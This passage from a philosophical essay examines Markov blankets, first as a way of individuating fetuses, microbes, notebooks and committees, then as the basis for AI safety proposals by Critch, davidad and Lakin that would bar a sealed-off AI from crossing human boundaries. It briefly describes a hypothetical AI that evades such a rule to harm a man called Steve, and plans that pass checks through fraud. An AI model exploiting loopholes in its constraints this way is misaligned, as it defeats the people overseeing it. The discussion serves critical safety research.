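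The three positions therefore differ in what they add to the mathematics. Hohwy adds that only something that handles prediction errors the way the brain does can be part of a mind, Clark adds that the boundary depends on an investigator's purposes, and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein add that a person and a tool can infer as a unit. Calculating a blanket would give someone who rejected one of these additions no reason to accept it.

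### Pregnancy, gut bacteria and a notebook in constant use

Bruineberg and colleagues list two papers that apply Markov blankets to the question of what an individual is. One, by Ciaunica, Constant and colleagues, is about "co-embodiment" in the womb. The other, by Sims, is about symbiosis, in which different species live in close association. Blankets are easy to find in both cases.

Suppose, to keep pregnancy simple, that a fetus and the outside world affect each other only through the mother's body. She affects the fetus only through the placenta and the wall of the womb, and she affects the world only through her body's outer surface. Three blankets then exist at once:

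- The placenta and the wall of the womb form a blanket around the fetus.
- The outer surface forms a blanket around the mother and the fetus together.
- All of these surfaces together form a blanket around the mother alone, with the fetus outside it.

In real pregnancies, the screening is imperfect. Sounds reach the fetus through the fluid around it, for example, and some of its cells cross the placenta and can survive in the mother for decades. But even perfect screening wouldn't show whether the fetus is part of the mother or a separate organism inside her, because we could draw the same three blankets for her kidney, which is part of her, and for a tapeworm, which is not. To decide, we would need to know which biological relations make one thing part of another. Whether the fetus is a person is a further question, and people who disagree about it usually disagree about what gives someone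 moral standing, such as the ability to feel or the prospect of a future life.

Bacteria are not persons, but the ones living in a human body still raise the question of what counts as part of a person. Clark cites a claim that microbes make up as much as 90% of the body's cells, although more recent estimates are closer to half. Each microbe has its own membrane, which may serve as a blanket. The lining of the gut could be part of a blanket that leaves gut bacteria outside, and the body's outer surface could be part of one that includes them.

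Having a blanket of its own doesn't make something a separate individual. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria and still have membranes, but biologists count them as parts of the cell because they can't live alone, depend on genes in the cell's nucleus and pass to new cells when the cell divides. Gut bacteria meet these conditions less well, so there is a biological case for treating them as residents rather than parts. Deciding what belongs to a person requires a different criterion. A transplanted kidney carries somebody else's genes, but once it is working, most people would say it belongs to the recipient.

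Otto can also be given a narrow or a wide blanket. The narrow one consists of everything he perceives and does, including reading and writing in his notebook. The wide one encloses the notebook too, so it has to include whatever else can change the pages, such as rain or another person's pen. If a friend corrects an address while Otto is asleep, the narrow blanket implies that the friend has changed something in Otto's surroundings, which he will find out when he next looks, while the wide one implies that the friend has changed one of Otto's beliefs. Both blankets can screen off the inside from the outside equally well, so choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of belief that says, for example, whether someone can believe something he has never read or heard.

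### Blankets within blankets

Nested blankets might connect cells, people and societies in one account. According to *The Markov blankets of life*, things with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. Clark suggests that learning can create new collective forms such as nation-states. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead and his co-authors treat the blankets at all these scales as real. Facchin takes them to mean that we select the blanket we need according to our interests.

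Smaller parts can form a larger blanket. In a large sheet of tissue made of identical cells, suppose each cell exchanges a chemical equally with its four neighbours. In a square of 100 cells, the 36 along the edge screen the 64 inside from the rest of the sheet. These 36 cells form a blanket, and each may have a blanket of its own. But the square is not an organ, because every other square of that size in the sheet has the same kind of blanket. The cells of a liver also form a larger unit, and they make up an organ because of the work they do together.

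By analogy, a firm's blanket would consist of the employees who deal with outsiders, such as sales staff and receptionists, and everyone else would be inside. But the employees inside, unlike cells deep in a tissue, have their own contact with the outside world. A treasurer who never meets a customer may read at breakfast that a bank is in trouble and move the firm's money that morning. The news then changes what the firm does without passing through the sales staff or receptionists.

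A better candidate for a firm's blanket is everything its employees perceive and do. If each person's senses and actions screen that person's mind from everything else, then several people's senses and actions together screen all their minds from everything else. This follows from the definition of conditional independence, and it gives any set of people a blanket, whether they are a firm or twelve strangers on a bus. The same blanket screens the members' minds from one another, so it provides no evidence that they form a group.

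A supporter could answer that conversations between colleagues belong inside the firm. If no outsider overhears them, we can remove them from the blanket and keep only the employees' dealings with the rest of the world. Even when the blanket is known, the employees' minds will then still depend on one another far more than the minds of strangers on a bus would. This is a more promising way to detect a group, but the dependence among members distinguishes the firm from the strangers, who also have a blanket. Friends from different firms who talk every evening would show such dependence too.

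### Modelling a pair of agents

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, give a formal design for the smallest kind of group, a pair, in which a person and a computer are both active inference agents. Each has preferences about which states to be in, a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and a model of what it would sense in each state. To choose an action, each agent simulates the futures that might follow and scores them by expected free energy.

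Each agent perceives and acts only through its own blanket. The computer's display changes what the person sees, and the person's actions change what the computer's sensors register, so each is part of the other's environment. Either agent can also contain a model of the other. For example, the computer might predict how the person will react to a message, and the person might predict how the computer will interpret that reaction.

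Murray-Smith and colleagues present a theory and report no simulations, so they have no result that shows such a pair behaving as a unit. Their approach also can't show where the agents end, because the modeller draws the blankets in advance. In their account, the modeller can treat only the person as an active inference agent, or only the computer, or can put an agent in the interface, with both the person and the computer as its environment. A designer can choose whichever arrangement suits the task, but the same person at the same desk can then be an agent in one model and part of the environment in another.

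### Two committees with a shared member

Human groups, unlike the two agents in the pair, often overlap. Suppose Ana, Bo and Sam form a finance committee, and Sam, Cal and Dee form a buildings committee. The finance committee is equally likely to approve or reject a new roof, and it emails its decision to the buildings committee. One email in five is wrong because the secretary attaches the wrong minutes. If the buildings committee believes the roof was approved, it hires a roofer, unless it can't find one, which happens 10% of the time.

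If Sam belonged to neither committee, the emails would be a blanket. Someone who had read them could learn nothing more about the finance committee's decision by checking whether a roofer was at work. The same emails would be a blanket for each committee, since the emails one committee sent are the ones the other received.

If Sam sits on both committees, she knows what the finance committee decided. Half the time, whatever the decision was, she mentions it at the buildings committee's meeting. Cal and Dee trust her over the email.

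| What someone knows, besides an email that reports approval | Chance that the finance committee approved the roof |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 80% |
| The buildings committee hired a roofer | 89% |
| The buildings committee did not hire a roofer | 42% |
| Sam said nothing about it, whether or not they hired a roofer | 80% |

The emails no longer screen off the committees from each other, because the choice of roofer is now evidence of what Sam said. Adding Sam's remarks to the blanket screens them off again. If Sam also carries news back, the blanket has to include what she hears from Cal and Dee.

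This blanket consists of the emails and Sam's exchanges with Cal and Dee, so Sam is on the same side as Ana and Bo. Another blanket, consisting of the emails and Sam's exchanges with Ana and Bo, puts her on the same side as Cal and Dee. If the committees have no other contact, both blankets can screen off one side from the other exactly. Neither matches the membership lists, on which Sam belongs to both committees. A blanket's inside and outside can't overlap, so they can't be the two full committees.

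Making Sam herself the blanket doesn't solve the problem. Both committees influence her, so she is a collider, like the lamp that lights when two coins match.

The committees' rules, unlike Markov blankets, can determine who is a member. Sam is a member of both committees because the rules give her a vote in each, count her toward each quorum, and make her responsible for what each committee does. An adviser who attended the same meetings and made the same remarks would produce the same probabilities as Sam but would not be a member of either committee. If Sam leaves the room because of a conflict of interest, she may stop influencing the decision, but she is still a member.

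### Who has interests and claims?

Such rules determine who can sign the roofer's contract and who has to pay. They can apply even when there is very little for a blanket to enclose. A company that has no employees and does no business for a year can still own a building and owe tax on it. Twelve friends who talk every day are much more closely linked statistically, but they own nothing as a group unless they set up some legal arrangement.

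Something has interests if events can go well or badly for it. Interests are different from legal claims, since a baby has interests before anyone writes rules about it. The square of 100 cells has a blanket, but nothing is good or bad for the square. People disagree about whether a firm has interests of its own, beyond those of its owners, workers and customers, and both sides could accept the same description of its blanket.

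Blankets can overlap. Otto has one, and so does Otto together with his notebook. If everything with a blanket had interests, Otto's headache would be bad for two beings, and buying a second notebook would add a third, but nobody counts suffering this way. Hohwy would avoid the problem by recognising only the agent behind the senses, and Clark by recognising one agent whose boundaries change. Both still need a view about which units have interests, and blankets don't supply one.

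A pluralist can accept all of this and still defend blankets by arguing that a general theory of agents doesn't have to give each agent a single boundary, and that choosing one with the help of further assumptions isn't arbitrary. Fabry (2017), in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, defends a pluralism about explanation against Hohwy's claim that only the brain matters. Clark points out that a liver cell and a liver have different boundaries, as do the digestive and immune systems, and that biologists need all of them.

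Pluralism works well for explanation. A surgeon replacing a lens needs to know where the eye ends, while a teacher may do better to treat a child, a pencil and a sheet of paper as one system for doing long division. Both can be right because they are explaining different things.

Some decisions about persons, however, allow only one answer. An election official has to know how many votes Otto gets, and a hospital has to know whose consent it needs before operating on a fetus. A pluralist can treat voting and consent as two more purposes, each with its own boundary, but those boundaries then depend on what we think about political equality or a woman's authority over her own body. Two doctors could agree on every Markov blanket in a pregnant woman's body and still disagree about whose consent they need.

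## Can a Markov blanket support a rule against crossing an agent's boundary?

Surgeons may not cut into a patient without consent. Some writers on AI safety want to give powerful AI systems a broader rule against crossing people's boundaries. They hope to define these boundaries mathematically, so that a computer could check whether a plan would violate them, and several have turned to Markov blankets for the definition.

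### Protecting people without a theory of value

An AI system designed to promote people's good would need an account of what is good for them, and people have never agreed on one. An incomplete account could be dangerous. For example, a system designed to promote only health might keep everyone indoors. A rule against crossing people's boundaries doesn't need a full account of their good, because it only limits what the system may do to them and leaves them to pursue whatever they value.

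The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". As Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, explains, an observer can only infer preferences indirectly, from behaviour. Boundaries are patterns in the flow of information, so observers with different values could often measure them in the same way, by counting bits. (A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin.)

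David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes a related "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). It is that there is a set of features, all understandable to people, that would make a catastrophe very unlikely if an AI system kept them within limits. *Safety first* reports his analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. He thinks boundaries could supply such features. The resulting rule would demand more than "don't kill everyone", but much less than everything humanity would endorse on reflection.

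In davidad's plan, people would keep a very capable AI system sealed off and take from it only plans for limited tasks. Each plan would have to pass safety checks, including one that it does not violate "the natural boundaries of humans", as *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes him. Chris Lakin described the task to him as locating the important boundaries in the world and then protecting them. In their dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) agree that this would achieve much, but not all, of what "safety" should mean, and that Markov blankets could help locate the boundaries.

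### Critch's directed blanket

The mathematics comes from Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the complete state of the world at each time step t into four parts:

- Vₜ is the interior, which he calls the viscera.
- Aₜ is the active part of the boundary, which the interior mainly controls.
- Pₜ is the passive part of the boundary, which the environment mainly controls.
- Eₜ is the environment.

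For a woman talking in a room, V might include her thoughts, A the muscles she speaks with, P her eyes and ears, and E the room. Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because some influence may bypass it, and directed because he measures inward and outward leakage separately:

Infil(φ) = Agg_{t≥0} Mut_φ((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(φ) = Agg_{t≥0} Mut_φ((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

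Here φ gives the probability of each possible history of the world, and Mut is conditional mutual information. Infiltration is how much the room reveals about the woman's next thoughts and actions to someone who already knows her present thoughts, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much her thoughts reveal about what happens next outside, beyond what her actions and surroundings reveal. A scanner that displayed her thoughts on a screen would cause exfiltration. Agg combines the values from each time step, for example by taking their average or maximum.

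The free energy literature also divides the blanket into sensory and active variables, as Rosas and colleagues note. But Friston's steady-state blanket has to explain any match between inside and outside at the same instant, so it fails for the office worker who remembers the tide table from breakfast. Critch instead measures how much the outside adds to a prediction of the next interior state when the present interior state is known. The worker's memory is part of the present interior, so the sea adds nothing and there is no infiltration. Critch's measures are closer to the restrictions on direct influence in Friston's four equations.

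Critch also rejects the idea that living systems minimise free energy. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they can strike bargains that save energy for other goals. In his view, they are more likely to exist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they minimise surprise. His definition of a living system therefore also requires the interior and boundary to make decisions together that keep the whole arrangement going, which excludes a pebble even if it has no leakage.

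Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, praised this definition but doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive. In a handshake, for example, both people move both hands. Critch replied that one could calculate how much each side controls each feature and assign it to the side with more control. This gives every feature a label, but a hand that the other person controls 51% of the time would count as a perception.

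### Seven thousandths of a bit

A small example shows what the leakage measures can detect. Suppose the environment is a single bit, which a fair coin sets to 0 or 1 at each step. The interior is also a single bit. With probability 0.1 it copies the environment's bit directly, bypassing the boundary, and otherwise a second fair coin sets it. The interior's next bit then matches the environment's with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the infiltration is

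1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits per step

This could be harmless noise, such as a faint hum that slightly changes the timing of a nerve signal. But suppose a faulty cable gives someone a severe shock at random on one step in 1,700, and that they recover by the next step. The infiltration is again about 0.007 bits per step. If each step is a day, they suffer a shock every four or five years.

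| What reaches the interior | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| A copied bit one time in ten, otherwise a coin toss | 0.007 bits |
| A severe shock on one step in 1,700, at random | 0.007 bits |
| A severe shock on half of all steps, at random | 1 bit |
| A severe shock on every step | 0 bits |

The last row is zero because mutual information measures how much uncertainty the environment removes, and if the shocks never stop, there is no uncertainty about whether the next one is coming. Using the maximum over time instead of the average would not help with the rare shock, because the figure for a single step already averages over everything that might happen in that step.

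The zero also depends on φ. If φ includes histories in which somebody switches the cable off, the constant shocks show up as leakage, so somebody has to decide which histories to include and how probable they are. A more natural approach is to ask what would happen if someone intervened on the cable, much as DeepMind's test for agents changes the effects of an action. That would detect the constant shocks, but it would only show that the cable changes the person, which a pacemaker also does.

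### From leakage to violation

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) moves most directly from leakage to a rule, defining boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets. Lakin accepts that some leakage always occurs, such as viruses in the air, and says that people actively try to reduce it. To find the blankets, he suggests algorithms that infer causes from data, including those in *Discovering Agents*. Somebody has to choose the variables before these algorithms can be used, and Lakin reports only that one researcher in the field thought they might possibly find agents in the real world.

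If violation is defined as infiltration, the length of a time step also matters, although Critch says he doesn't think it is crucial. Suppose the boundary is the outer two millimetres of a man's body, including his eyes. A bullet travelling at 400 metres per second covers 0.4 millimetres in a millionth of a second, so with steps that short it spends several steps inside the boundary before it reaches his heart. During those steps it belongs to P, so being shot causes no infiltration. With steps of one second, the bullet can be in the air at one step and in his heart at the next, which counts as infiltration. But he can also see a flash and react to it within a second, so ordinary sight counts as infiltration too, and neither step length separates seeing from being shot.

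Critch has a better way to distinguish a flash of light from a bullet. He describes a living system by a decision rule that gives the probabilities of its next interior and active states, based on the present states of its interior and boundary. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero, and it must keep describing the system over time. It still describes a man after a flash of light, because he can still make decisions, but it stops describing him after a bullet in the heart.

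This also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. His example is two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and Bailey opens up according to that rule, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary.

davidad gives a third definition in a comment on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, Lakin's main case for the idea. It compares a model in which the surroundings affect a person only through the usual channels, such as the senses, with a model that allows any influence. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's. For example, if someone injects a sleeping man with a sedative, the first model can't explain why he sleeps through his alarm, but the second can. This definition avoids the problem with the bullet because it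 doesn't treat the boundary as a region of space, but it depends on which model of a person somebody has chosen as normal.

### Surgery

A surgeon who removes a tumour crosses the patient's boundary under all of these definitions except Critch's, which distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. *Safety first* quotes an early statement of davidad's view that accepts this consequence, saying that an AI system probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because cancer is inside the blanket, but could protect them from violence and pandemics.

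Davidad later used surgery to explain why the theory needs "boundary protocols", or rules for when an agent may open its boundary. Without them, he said, an overzealous protector could stop the surgeon even though the patient had agreed to the operation. He credited the idea to Critch but told Lakin that he didn't see how to fill in its mathematical details.

The details are difficult because consent depends on what people agreed beforehand, not on what happens at the boundary. If a patient agrees to lose her left kidney and the surgeon takes the right one, the cut may be just as deep and the blood loss the same, but the operation is an assault because of the meaning of the form she signed that morning. Critch makes a similar point with an electrician whom a homeowner lets in to do repairs. The electrician may work on the thermostat but may not use it to send emails from the homeowner's account.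 Working out the scope of the permission means understanding what the two people agreed.

A supporter can reply that adding consent is not a problem, since the law of assault also combines a physical boundary with consent. This is a good reply as long as the boundary still helps determine which acts are permitted. One commenter on Lakin's post worries that it won't. If we draw people's boundaries widely enough to cover everything that matters to them, others will have to cross them constantly, and only implied consent will separate permitted crossings from forbidden ones.

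### Persuasion

Suppose a woman's bank phones to warn her of fraud and advises her to move her savings. Another woman gets the same advice from a fraudster posing as her bank. Both women take in the words through their ears and then make a decision, so neither call causes infiltration. Davidad's definition doesn't distinguish the calls either, because a model of someone who hears a warning, believes it and acts on it predicts both women equally well.

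In the same comment thread, davidad says that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but that damaging sounds and stimuli far outside the range people normally encounter would. He is less sure about advertising, since its usual methods are "already pretty bad", and he calls this "a weak point" of the concept. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, and having other AI systems reject any action that looks like a message. Another suggestion is to add a test for deception, which would require a model of what people believe.

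A ban on messages would block fraud, but also honest warnings. A test for deception is more promising, but it relies on concepts such as belief and truth, which the leakage measures don't use. Critch treats letting someone change your preferences as a way of opening a boundary, and asks what rules should govern it. He thinks people cooperate partly by picking up one another's preferences, so he doesn't want to forbid such changes. He doesn't have a rule yet, but he hopes to learn from embryos, whose cells build a body by opening and closing channels to one another.

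Persuasion also complicates the view that consent makes surgery permissible. A surgeon who lies about a tumour may get the patient to sign a consent form without violating any boundary, and the signature then permits the operation. A theory that relies on consent therefore needs an account of when deception invalidates it.

### Pollution

Polluted air enters the lungs in the same way as clean air, so a rule against bypassing the boundary would either allow both or forbid both, depending on whether breathing counts as one of the usual channels. The comments on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* raise the same problem for cells. A virus often gets in because the cell admits it, and one commenter cannot say how this differs from taking in nutrients without referring to what the cell prefers.

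Davidad's answer is to specify clean air and water separately. Critch could say that poisoned air violates a boundary when it stops the person's decision rule from working. This would cover a lethal dose, but many pollutants do damage gradually and come from many sources. Suppose each of 10,000 drivers raises a child's chance of an asthma attack this year by one in 100,000. Together they raise it by about ten percentage points, although each driver's effect is too small to detect. A limit on each driver's leakage would permit this harm unless it were almost zero, which would forbid nearly all driving. A limit on the total would protect the child, but somebody would have to divide the permitted amount among the drivers.

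### Withholding food

According to davidad, starving someone by destroying all their food sources without touching them is "almost surely not" a piercing of their boundary. He is certain that withholding a cure from a dying person is not one, because it is an omission. He thinks enclosing someone's house in concrete probably is one, because a model of typical people has them walking freely between nearby streets. But if the person is already imprisoned, adding more concrete makes no further difference to the model's accuracy, so it would not be a new violation.

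Lakin suggested that property rights could extend the boundary to cover food. The person who raised the example replied that farmers own most people's food sources. If an AI system bought all the farmland and stopped selling food, it would respect the farmers' property, but everyone else would go hungry.

Critch's theory has more to offer here, because he says that a living system also needs surroundings hospitable enough for it to survive. He suggests that "enough" food for a person means enough to keep them functioning. This explains why starvation is bad for a living system, but not who has to feed it. Parents have a duty to feed their baby that a stranger in another country does not have, even if both could easily do it.

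### A minimum of protection

Supporters don't claim that the rule covers everything. Lakin describes it as "bare minimum safety", and davidad would add a few constructive goals, such as providing clean water, food and breathable air. A law against murder is worth having even though it doesn't meet people's other needs, and this rule could also be useful if it reliably prevented the worst acts and other rules dealt with the rest.

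How useful the rule is depends on the kind of system it has to restrain. Another commenter on Lakin's post imagines an AI system that wants to hurt a man called Steve but must respect his boundary. It could create minds that he would care about and make them suffer without telling him. Its designers could forbid this, but a system cleverer than they are might find methods they had not thought of. The commenter concludes that it is safer to build a system that doesn't want to hurt Steve.

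Davidad's plan partly answers this, because the AI system would only propose plans for limited tasks and not act freely in the world. A checker with plenty of time to examine one plan for a water plant has an easier job than a guard who must anticipate everything a hostile system might do. But the checker can only enforce the definition it has, so if that definition allows fraud, a plan that relies on fraud will pass.

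### Would the rule be neutral?

Part of the rule's appeal is that people with very different values might all accept it. Two neighbours who disagree about religion can still agree that somebody broke a lock. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems as a "Schelling" concept, which parties settle on without discussion because it stands out. He calls this speculation, but thinks a theorem may support it. He adds that the ethical rules for research on human subjects already protect autonomy, and that they apply to scientists whatever their other values.

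People of any religion or party who use mutual information to calculate leakage should get the same result once they have agreed on the variables, the probabilities and the boundary. But each of these choices can favour one side of a moral dispute.

Every group of variables has a blanket, so someone has to decide which blankets the rule protects. Lakin proposes a minimal membrane for each agent or moral patient that "humanity values", which makes the choice of what to protect depend on values. A comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue gives examples where people would have to choose between several possible boundaries, including when a fetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. People who disagree on these questions won't regard the choice as neutral just because the leakage calculation is neutral.

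Applying a rule against crossing boundaries also requires a moral choice about scale. Lakin's examples of things with boundaries include a bacterium, a person and a nation. Antibiotics save a person by killing bacteria, and some do so by breaking down the bacteria's outer walls. If a government tortures its citizens, rescuing them may violate the nation's boundary, but staying away leaves their own boundaries unprotected. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes davidad's proposal for a "night watchman" that could threaten force to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. If the only way to stop an attacker is to injure him, the watchman needs a way to decide whose boundary comes first.

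People could have similar disputes about how much leakage to permit. The commenter who raised fetuses and euthanasia also asks how much of a toxin one person may give another, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. A limit on wood smoke that suits someone with a fireplace may be too high for a neighbour with asthma, even if they agree on every measurement of the smoke.

The form of the rule also favours one view of justice. It forbids taking a rich man's bread if his property is part of his boundary, but it doesn't require him to share any. Some people think justice requires exactly this, while others think a person with plenty wrongs the hungry by refusing to help. Adding food to the list of constructive goals moves the rule towards the second view, but somebody then has to decide how much food to provide and at whose expense.

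Supporters can give up complete neutrality and still have a good case. Davidad needs a rule that is stricter than "don't kill everyone" and weaker than a full morality, which leaves a lot of room. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should not kill or assault healthy adults, whatever they think about fetuses, bacteria or property. A rule limited to such cases could have very wide support. It would rest on a moral belief that people already share, and the blanket would be used to measure whether the system had respected that belief. The measure would then have to agree with the belief in clear cases. Infiltration does not, because it can be the same for a faint hum and a severe shock.

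The commenter on the dialogue suggests taking boundaries from existing law in the disputed cases. This would make the rule easier to adopt, because designers would not have to settle every moral question themselves. But laws on abortion, euthanasia and land differ between countries, so the same system would protect different boundaries depending on where it was used, and it would be no more neutral than the laws it enforced.
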